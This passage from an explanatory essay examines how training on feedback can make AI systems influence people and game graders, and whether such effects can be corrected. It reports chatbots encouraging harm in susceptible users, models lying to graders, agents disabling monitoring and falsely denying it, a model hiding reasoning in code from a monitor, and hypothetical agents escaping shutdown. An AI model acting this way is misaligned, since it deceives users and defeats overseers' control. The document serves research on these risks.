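The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers because their method found new behavior only through random variation in the chatbot's answers. Small variations were apparently enough, since if a slightly more encouraging answer gets more approval, the next version is more encouraging on average, and its random variations start from there. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful under the same training.

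Only part of this is influence on people. In therapy talk and politics, users arrived with a wish or an opinion and the chatbot learned to approve of it. Such flattery raises the score without needing to change the user. The advice setting is closer to what premise 4 describes, because the chatbot's ratings rose when a hesitant user went ahead and then had a good experience. But Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, since they arranged for the harmful choice to turn out well.

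No conversation lasted more than two turns, so training could reward a two-step maneuver at most. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The experiment shows habits that were rewarded quickly, and it neither supports nor refutes the claim that longer horizons make influence worse.

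### Two users in a hundred

Many people in a therapy-like conversation would prefer an honest answer to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated that setting with two kinds of user. Most users were independent and approved of sound advice. The rest, whom the researchers call gameable, approved of harmful encouragement, and their profiles included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while advising nearly everyone else appropriately. It also learned this when the profiles didn't mention gullibility.

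The chatbot scored best by telling the gameable users apart from the other 98% and encouraging only the gameable ones, because encouraging everyone would have lost the others' approval. The same trained model was used with both groups, and it encouraged harm mainly where doing so raised its score. This comparison helps to separate an incentive from a side effect, much as the centrist user did in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

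Harm this narrow is also easy to miss. If 2% of users were gameable, and all of their conversations but no others were harmful, an auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests missed the harm too. With 2% gameable users, the chatbot's scores on tests of flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

### Safeguards that backfired

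One of the two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

The other approach was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a simple instruction, then a longer set of principles, then a five-point scale of harm with a strict cutoff. They also tried training the chatbot against the flagged answers instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but none of these versions was clearly the best.

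In booking help, the filter caught lies about successful bookings, so the chatbot stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed this, and users would also be less likely to notice it. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that remained.

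*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in training with automated monitors. If developers penalize the cheating that a monitor detects, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses.

### Simulated users and real ones

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built in the weakness that the chatbot exploited. They decided what the users would reward, and the users rewarded it consistently. Real people rate conversations only occasionally, and for many reasons, which would make such a pattern harder for a model to learn.

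Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users who sometimes approve of things that harm them. Such users almost certainly exist, since some people like to hear that they are right, some can't see what the software did, and others rate an answer before its consequences arrive. That is enough for the experiment to show that a chatbot can learn to target such users, but not how often a commercial chatbot would. That would also depend on how easily it could identify susceptible users from their conversations.

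The researchers didn't test on real users, because repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might encourage drug use would have been costly and ethically doubtful. They point to a user study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. That result makes it harder to dismiss the simulations as an artifact of artificial users. But those people were acting as graders, and the models convinced them that wrong answers were right, which is a milder form of influence than changing how someone lives.

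Longer trials with real chatbot users have mostly measured how chatbots affect people. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys trials lasting three to twelve weeks, which tracked outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and psychological dependence. Some compared chatbots with different personalities, such as flattering or relationship-seeking ones. Such trials can't show whether training on people's ratings would make a chatbot behave in these ways. Testing that would require retraining a chatbot on real users' ratings and checking whether it began to treat susceptible people differently. The nearest real-world case is the flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, but that was not a controlled experiment.

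To look for signs of intent, Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot reason in private before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning looks more like a justification for behavior that training rewarded than a long-term plan.

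### Siding with the grader

Most reinforcement learning for today's strongest models uses graders rather than thumbs-up ratings from users. On a coding task, for example, a model may earn reward when its program passes certain tests. A model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about their graders.

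They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each wrote compact loops:

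Grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If the rates were 70% and 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because capable models may treat the statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code that users preferred.

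The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's model o3, all from one training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. They measured three aspects of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. Later versions tended to side more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little across versions, so later versions weren't simply more obedient to whatever they read.

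A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to be impossible without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

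The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But its honesty had come to depend more on that belief, which is a problem if a grader is mistaken or absent. Before the researchers added any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition.

This experiment is good evidence that models can learn to follow a grader, which is different from influencing one. In the terms used earlier, following a grader is closer to learning than to steering. A model might go on to deceive or tamper with its grader if that earned a higher score, but the experiment did not test this.

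The behavior is also more flexible than a fixed habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, contrasts it with a model that cheats by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering the grader. The late version of o3 instead changed its behavior when it learned something new about the grader. This flexibility still doesn't require planning beyond the current task. A model might follow its grader for approval itself or to protect some longer-term goal, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

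A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an OpenAI model that, before its alignment training, speculated at length about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted. The post concludes that such reasoning allows almost any interpretation.

The upward trend may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Olmo may have had too little of this training or been trained on different tasks, or the effect may be specific to o3. Awareness of being tested can evidently grow without this effect. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement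 learning roughly doubled how often a model from the same family mentioned that it might be in a test.

### Why varied training might favor seeking reward

Theory also gives a reason to expect the pattern seen in o3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

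Part of the reasoning comes from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. Let T be the share of a model's answers that have some trait, such as mentioning the grader. Let s be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for any other, and let ω be the factor by which one round of training multiplies that answer's probability. If the trait of each answer stays fixed during training, then

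change in T = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when training favors answers that have the trait. Suppose 20% of answers mention the grader and earn an average reward of 0.8, the others earn an average of 0.6, and each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward. The share that mention the grader is 25% after one round and about 82% after ten. The trait can spread even if the mention itself earns no reward, as when the answers that mention the grader also happen to be more careful and the extra reward comes from the care.

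Variety matters because it leaves less practice for each narrow skill. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If all of them are in one environment, the model can perfect a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, the model gets only ten attempts at each local trick, but it can use all 10,000 to get better at working out what a grader checks.

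An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, works out when this is enough for reward-seeking to become dominant. In its simulations, more variety favored reward-seeking if reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and carried over to new environments at least as well as the narrow skills did. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed. The author warns that some assumptions are unrealistic. For example, the model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at a task in one of these ways doesn't help with the other.

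The same reasoning applies to anything that generalizes well. As a commenter on the post points out, arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Good conduct may also generalize. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that training on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behavior outside the training areas, and that the improvement held up under adversarial pressure. Varied training could therefore make a model more reward-seeking or better behaved, depending on which traits the rewards favor.

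None of this requires foresight, just as Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners didn't need it to cooperate. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes training as favoring patterns of thought that lead to their own selection, such as a "motivation" to close every bracket one opens. We can predict what a model will do from such a pattern without assuming that the model has a long-term goal.

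Current models differ greatly in how often they chase a score at the expense of the task, which is called reward hacking. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This spread is evidence against a strong version of premise 4, which holds that hard training on a score would make every capable model behave this way. But the tests covered only 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan warns in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

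### Agents and their monitors

An agent can also raise its score, or finish its task, by changing the systems around it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which other AI agents searched for ways to make a model misbehave. The audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacements for lost records without telling the user. These actions changed the agent's surroundings, but all of them served its task. Because the auditors kept adjusting the situation until something went wrong, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

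OpenAI has also disclosed cases from real work. As ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), agents in two cases took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be benign, with the agents being too persistent in carrying out instructions, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

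If persistence is the right explanation, the weaker monitoring was a side effect of following an instruction too broadly, and the agents gained nothing from escaping notice. This explanation fits the false denial less well. The agent might have been trying to hide what it had done, or repeating a trained habit of reporting that all is well, like the booking chatbot's claims of success. To test whether the agent misread its instruction, OpenAI could repeat the situation with monitoring that doesn't affect the agent's task or reward. If the agent still switched it off, that would suggest a misreading.

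Google built tests more like this for Gemini 4 Argon. According to its report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in situations designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Sabotage would have been better evidence of planning than anything in the OpenAI cases, because a model gains from disabling a monitor mainly through what it can do afterwards. Its absence is evidence against that kind of planning in this model, at least in the situations Google tested. The attempts to game the grading were aimed at the score on the current task, so a short-term habit explains them as well as planning does.

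Recognizing a test could have made the model behave better, but models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

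## Whether the effects can be corrected

Premise 5 is that correction will not reliably keep pace. The main reply is that a model that has learned to influence people is still software, and its developer can change it. A company keeps records of what its model did, can alter the objective for every user overnight, and can restore an earlier version if a new one goes wrong. The measured effects on people are mostly small or fade within months, so it is acceptable for a company to discover some of them after release. If influence grows gradually with capability, developers will also see many mild failures before a dangerous one and can learn from each. They don't need a perfect safeguard, as long as they notice harmful influence and repair it faster than it builds up.

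Corrections today mostly rely on what Farquhar and colleagues call patching, in which someone notices bad behavior and changes the reward function so that the behavior is no longer rewarded. Patching fails when nobody can recognize the behavior as bad, so researchers have looked for corrections that work even if no one has spotted the problem.

### What retraining repairs

Retraining on fresh data is a common correction, and it requires no diagnosis. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

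ε < γ/β

ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If changing the model's parameters by one unit never moves the data by more than half a unit, ε is 0.5. The other two symbols describe the loss function. γ is its minimum curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit. A large β lets a small shift in the data pull the next model a long way, while a large γ holds it in place. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever that number is below 1.

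For a forecaster that predicts a single number and measures loss by squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε only has to be below 1. The forecaster from the first section meets this condition because the average outcome was 1 + 0.5θ, which makes ε 0.5. Each round halved the remaining distance to 2. If the average were 1 + 1.2θ, the announcements would be 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. Retraining can also fail to settle when outcomes react abruptly to the forecast. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

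The theorem supports the reply when influence is weak. Retraining then settles quickly, and Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is also close to the performatively optimal one, so steering could improve on it only slightly. But the condition only guarantees that the model stops changing, and a stable model can still do harm.

Suppose a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. In one group, 10% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk and charged its lowest rate, and a predicted risk of p raises the default rate to 0.1 + 0.6p. The bank starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains repeatedly. Its forecasts rise to 10%, 16% and 19.6%, and eventually settle at 25%, which matches the actual default rate. The convergence condition holds because ε is 0.6. The final model is perfectly calibrated, but 15 of every 100 borrowers default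 only because the bank charges them more than its lowest rate.

Retraining removed the bank's error by raising its forecast of defaults, but each increase caused more defaults. The bank could reduce defaults by counting them as a cost in its objective. Retraining alone never will, because it only makes the forecast match what people do, without accounting for how the forecast affects them.

### Taking away the gain

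If a system influences people because this raises its score, removing the gain should remove the influence. Context swapping, the method that Krueger and colleagues tried, removes the gain by giving it to another learner. For example, ten learners work in ten copies of the same environment and move to a different copy after every step, so another learner inherits whatever changes each one has made.

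In the prisoner's dilemma test, context swapping rotates agents through copies of the environment, so the later reward for cooperating goes to the next agent in the same copy. Population-based training keeps the agents that do best compared with the others, so it no longer favors those that cooperate. If there are more agents than rounds between selection steps, no agent returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own cooperation.

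Krueger and colleagues report that context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior in both of their tests to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the simulated news service. It can't stop side effects, and every recommendation in that simulation changed the readers, whatever the recommender had learned.

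The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which would be hard to ensure on a real platform. The platform would have to divide its users into groups and rotate recommenders among them, but users in different groups read and share each other's posts.

### Charging for changes in taste

Designers can also make a system pay for the changes it causes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* describes how to do this before a recommender meets any users. The designers first train a model of users on records of past interactions, and use it to simulate how people's tastes would develop under the new recommender. They then compare the result with a development they trust, such as no change at all, or the drift that would occur if the platform showed content at random. The penalty depends on the gap

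D = Σ E[rating under induced tastes − rating under trusted tastes]

which adds up the expected differences for all the items that the user chooses. Suppose a user would rate an item 0.9 with the tastes that the recommender has produced, but 0.3 with the trusted ones. The gap is 0.6, so a system that pays the whole gap as a penalty earns only 0.3 from this item. It would do better with an item that rates 0.5 either way.

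In tests on simulated users, the recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the paper's measure of safe influence than the myopic one, which in turn scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalized recommender still generated engagement. But the long-term recommender's advantage in engagement had come mainly from users whose tastes had changed, so a company that measures success by engagement would have a reason to leave the penalty out.

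The penalty also depends on which changes the designers trust. No list of acceptable changes is complete, so the penalty discourages some harmless ones, such as a user's discovery of a new kind of music. In the simulation, random content made tastes drift away from where both ordinary recommenders pushed them, so it isn't a neutral baseline either.

A more serious problem for capable planners is that the penalty covers only the changes that the model of users can predict. If a recommender changes people in a way that never appeared in past records, it can keep the gain without being penalized. Training it harder against the penalty would then favor those changes.

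### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the gain without requiring a judgment about which changes are acceptable. The method is for advisers that predict the outcome of each available action. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success under plan A and a 25% chance under plan B, and the client chooses the plan with the better forecast. A forecaster scored on accuracy does better if the client chooses plan B, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

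Hudson uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the client chooses plan A, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster instead says that plan A has only a 20% chance, the client chooses plan B, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

The remedy is to use two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by pushing the client towards plan B, because the easier plan raises both scores equally. A forecaster that lies about plan A while the other is honest does worse, because a client who believes the more favorable forecast for each plan will choose plan A, and the liar's expected score is then about −0.22.

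Hudson proves that with two competing forecasters, the client takes the best action in any equilibrium, where neither forecaster can do better by changing only its own answers. In toy experiments, this competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and it worked faster than removing the incentive to manipulate. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and that forecasts affect the outcome only through the client's choice of action. It therefore doesn't apply to a forecast that discourages the people who carry out the plan.

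### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A planner can't learn a long manipulative strategy from rewards that stop after one step, but ordinary myopic training also prevents it from learning useful long strategies. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is an attempt by Farquhar and colleagues to keep some of the useful ones. After each step, the agent receives

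immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step led to. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer already expects to work.

In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program, which was scored partly on those tests. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, not how thorough they were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. If the task were to recognize prime numbers, for example, the model could test only primes, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass.

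Farquhar and colleagues found that this model earned high rewards but did badly on better, hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but did much better on the hidden tests. Its reward for the program never affected how it learned to write tests, so it gained nothing by making them easy. The researchers also proved that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control rewards in later steps, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

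Under MONA, an agent still gains if it can mislead the overseer about how useful its current step will be, and MONA does not stop a chatbot from flattering a user for immediate approval. The overseer's approval must also stay independent of observed results. When the researchers let it depend on outcomes, strategies that exploited the reward over several steps could return. Even with independent approval, an agent might pursue such strategies because of habits it learned in another part of its training.

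MONA can reduce an agent's performance, because the agent can't learn from experience a plan whose value the overseer fails to foresee. The researchers give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move baffled expert players until they saw how the game developed. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the present risks are too limited to justify the loss of performance. If they are right about this trade-off, MONA would reduce performance most when models can find plans that people can't, which is also when developers would need it most.

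### Training without feedback from consequences

Bengio and colleagues propose training that doesn't depend in any way on what an answer does after release. In their design for Scientist AI, software first rewrites the training data so that measurements and proofs are presented as facts, while most text is presented as a record that a particular person said something at a particular time. The predictor then has to explain why people say things, including when they boast or deceive, instead of learning to talk like them.

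Training brings the predictor's answers as close as possible to the probabilities that follow from this fixed dataset by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. In this approach, called consequence-invariant training, the predictor can learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but no reward, penalty or choice between versions may depend on those effects. This would rule out the method used by the company in the earlier example, which tried three forecasts on the coin and kept the most accurate.

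Separate code then uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the code withholds the answer.

The answers would still affect people, and designers may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run. A series of such predictors could then follow the same path as the bank's model. But training would no longer push predictors towards the 75% forecast for the coin.

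A dangerous predictor could still emerge by accident. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the probability of this:

Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here, a predictor is dangerous if its answers, even after the safety check, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so its value depends on whether R and C are small.

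The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 critical messages for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance of occurring and the errors were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

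Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, errors could be far from independent. If a predictor wrongly treated flattery as never making people dependent, that one error could lead it to approve all 10,000 messages. The theorem also measures danger by what the available data support. If those data suggested that flattery was harmless, the predictor could meet the design's standard of honesty and still let the chatbot harm its users.

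The argument that C is small is that no training signal favors harm, so training would favor dangerous predictors only by accident. Hudson describes one way this might happen. A model trained only on historical data could still begin to influence outcomes once it is in use and can recognize that its answers affect them. Bengio and colleagues would expect such a model to be rare, but they acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low, but could not by themselves confirm that it is high enough.

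The safety check evaluates answers one at a time, so it could miss a serious effect that builds up slowly across many acceptable answers. The paper separately assumes that this won't happen, and designers must check that assumption for each use. The paper does not cover deliberate misuse, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or interactions between predictors. The design is so far a set of requirements, without a finished method for rewriting the data.

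### Several answers that would come true

Even an honest predictor can face a choice between accurate answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. A forecast of 10% would be accurate once announced, and so would a forecast of 90%. A forecast of 80% would also be accurate, but a slight disturbance would push the chance of success towards 10% or 90%.

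Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer avoids the choice, but the answer then describes a situation that ends as soon as the founder reads it. Bengio and colleagues instead leave the choice to the code around the predictor. That code must follow an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm.

Under the set-valued proposal, the system reports a range set by a fixed mathematical rule, so it has no choice about what to report. Suppose the start-up would have a 40% chance if the oracle declined to answer. If people react to a range no more strongly than to the single numbers in it, one version of the rule gives a range from 10% to 40%. The 40% is the chance without an answer, and the 10% is the self-fulfilling forecast that the founder would reach by asking repeatedly. A more even-handed version includes every self-fulfilling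 forecast and gives 10% to 90%.

The two ranges could affect the investors very differently, and the designers have to decide which rule to use. A written rule is still an improvement, because outsiders can examine it more easily than a preference hidden inside a trained model. But the founder's prospects now depend partly on a decision the designers made before they had heard of her company.

### Withdrawing a harmful model

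In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas and validated users' doubts and anger. Users complained publicly, and within days OpenAI began to restore the previous version. The company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Its tests before release had missed the problem, although some testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

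This is good evidence for the reply. Training on user feedback had produced roughly the behavior that Williams and colleagues had found in simulations, and the company corrected it faster than a regulator could have opened an inquiry. The company didn't need a theory of performative effects or a way to measure people's tastes to do this.

But the conditions were favorable for correction. The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so millions of people could see it and compare it with how the model had behaved the week before. Most of them still disliked it. The old version was available, and the new one had had little time to change anyone's habits. If the model had influenced only the most susceptible 2% of users, as in the simulations, there would have been far fewer complaints.

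### Correcting a capable planner

A capable planner could make each of these conditions harder to meet. It could spread its influence over months of unremarkable conversations. If its training penalized influence that people noticed, the influence that remained would tend to be the kind they overlooked.

A model can learn to hide its reasoning from a monitor even in a task with only two steps. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model reviewed simulated loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed. A monitor checked the model's notes for references to nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to record the nationality in a code that the monitor missed, and then used that code to make its decision. Anyone who relied on the monitor would have concluded that nationality played no part. The model trained with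 MONA did not learn to do this. A monitor that searched a chatbot's notes for plans to persuade users could fail in the same way.

Testing a system on a few users first doesn't fully solve this problem. Rodemann and colleagues show that people in a trial may react differently from everyone else, so a trial can make a model look more reliable than it is. They propose measuring the reaction itself. For example, a navigation company can count how many drivers in the trial changed their route because of a prediction, and use that share to guarantee a limit on how wrong the model could be for the wider population. Retraining on the affected data can even improve the guarantee. This works for drivers because a change of route is easy to observe, but it is much harder to count how many people have changed what they want.

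If good behavior carried over from training to new situations, developers would depend less on spotting each failure. Results from Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that some good behavior does carry over. But when Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into a chatbot's training, it did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harm while users' approval still rewarded that behavior. Good behavior that carries over may therefore not survive long training on a score that rewards influence over people.

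Correction also needs judges whose standards the system hasn't shifted. Thumbs-up ratings, the approval in MONA and the trusted tastes in a preference penalty all depend on human judgment. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that such judgment is easy to sway. People tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak. They also favor a medical treatment more when told its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. If an assistant gradually teaches people to expect agreement, they may rate honest criticism as unhelpful, and retraining on their ratings would then make the assistant more agreeable.

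A company could recruit judges who don't use its assistant, or ask users in advance which changes they would accept. The first option becomes less useful as similar assistants spread to nearly everyone. The second holds people to their earlier standards even when they have changed their minds for good reasons. Using both would show when current users and outside judges begin to disagree, but not which of them is right.

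Finally, restoring an old model doesn't directly reverse the effects the newer one had on people. For most of the effects researchers have measured, restoring the software may be enough, since opinions that chatbots had shifted mostly moved back towards where they started. But on X, people continued to follow the accounts that the algorithm had shown them, so turning it off didn't undo its effect. A planner with a long horizon would often gain most from lasting changes like this.

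When a change is lasting, the harm depends on how long the company takes to notice it. Suppose an assistant with 100 million users made one in 1,000 of them permanently dependent on it each month. If the company withdrew it after a week, about 23,000 people would already be dependent. After a year, the number would be 1.2 million, and withdrawing the assistant would take away something they relied on.

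## Whether reshaping an environment amounts to a takeover

A company that withdraws a harmful assistant may leave people without something they depend on, but it still has control of the assistant, which it would lose in a takeover. Critics of premise 6 often reply that performative effects differ in kind from takeovers by systems that pursue goals. On this view, even a feed with a thousand times today's influence would not be the beginnings of a machine that seizes power.

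### Five cases

A takeover requires at least four things beyond a performative effect. The system needs a model of its own influence, so that it can predict how its actions will change people or institutions. It needs a goal about the future, because otherwise it gains nothing by preparing for later. It has to persist, trying another route when people block the first. And it must be able to overcome resistance, including from the people who run it.

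The following invented cases have more and more of these features:

1. A news feed shows whichever story is most likely to get a click, and its readers' tastes drift towards provocative stories.
2. An assistant narrows its user's tastes to burger and fries, as in Ammann's example.
3. A scheduling agent assigns shifts in a warehouse, and its score is the number of shifts it fills over a year. Workers with fixed weekly patterns are easier to plan around, so it gives better hours to people who stop swapping shifts.
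4. A logistics agent buys parts for a manufacturer and plans five years ahead. It places larger orders with suppliers that adopt its software and drop their other customers. When one refuses, it builds up a competitor.
5. An agent whose score comes from a team of auditors chooses what they see, helps the most trusting of them get promoted, and copies itself to places where nobody can switch it off.

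| Case | Models its own influence | Goal about the future | Persists when blocked | Overcomes resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News feed | No | No | No | No |
| Assistant | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Scheduling agent | Yes | Yes | Within its task | From single workers |
| Logistics agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | From suppliers, but not its owner |
| Agent that controls its auditors | Yes | Yes | Yes | From its owner too |

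The reply is right about the feed and the assistant. More influence over readers would not give the feed a model of that influence or a reason to defend it, and the feed would not resist if the company replaced it. Retraining on long-term results can add some persistence, since it may produce a new way to change readers after the company blocks an old one. But that persistence belongs to the training process, which the company controls.

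The scheduling agent is harder to classify. A manager who overrules its rosters makes them less predictable, just as a worker who swaps shifts does, and a score that counts filled shifts doesn't distinguish between the two. The agent may leave the manager alone because it can't influence her, or because its training taught it to respect her decisions. Only the second reason would still hold if the agent became much more capable. This case could therefore turn into the fifth without a new kind of objective, if the agent treated the people in charge as part of its environment and were able to change them.

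People may not notice anything wrong with the logistics agent's actions. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that people can identify and exclude harmful single actions, but can't be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimized actions is safe. No single order makes a supplier dependent, so a purchasing manager who reviewed the orders one by one might approve them all. But human purchasing managers also like suppliers who depend on them, and people don't call that a takeover.

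### Why almost any goal might favor power

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation of why an agent that fills shifts might care who audits it, even though it has no obvious reason to. The thesis is that some means, such as power, serve a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits its most prominent statements to Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. The plainest example is survival, since a system that no longer runs can't fill shifts or do anything else. Another is keeping one's present goals. If someone told the scheduling agent to give workers their favorite hours instead, it would probably fill fewer shifts, which is a loss by its present goal. Money, information and computing power are also useful for most purposes.

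Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue power, even if they don't value it for its own sake, as long as they are good at choosing means to their ends.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. They define the power that an agent has in a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

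R(s) is the reward for being in the situation, and V*(s) is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent could collect from there. E averages over many possible reward functions to measure how useful the situation is for goals in general. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction turns the total into a reward per step.

Suppose the reward for each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one situation forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 0.5. An agent that can stay in whichever of two situations it prefers has a power of about 0.67, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine situations to choose from, its power is 0.9.

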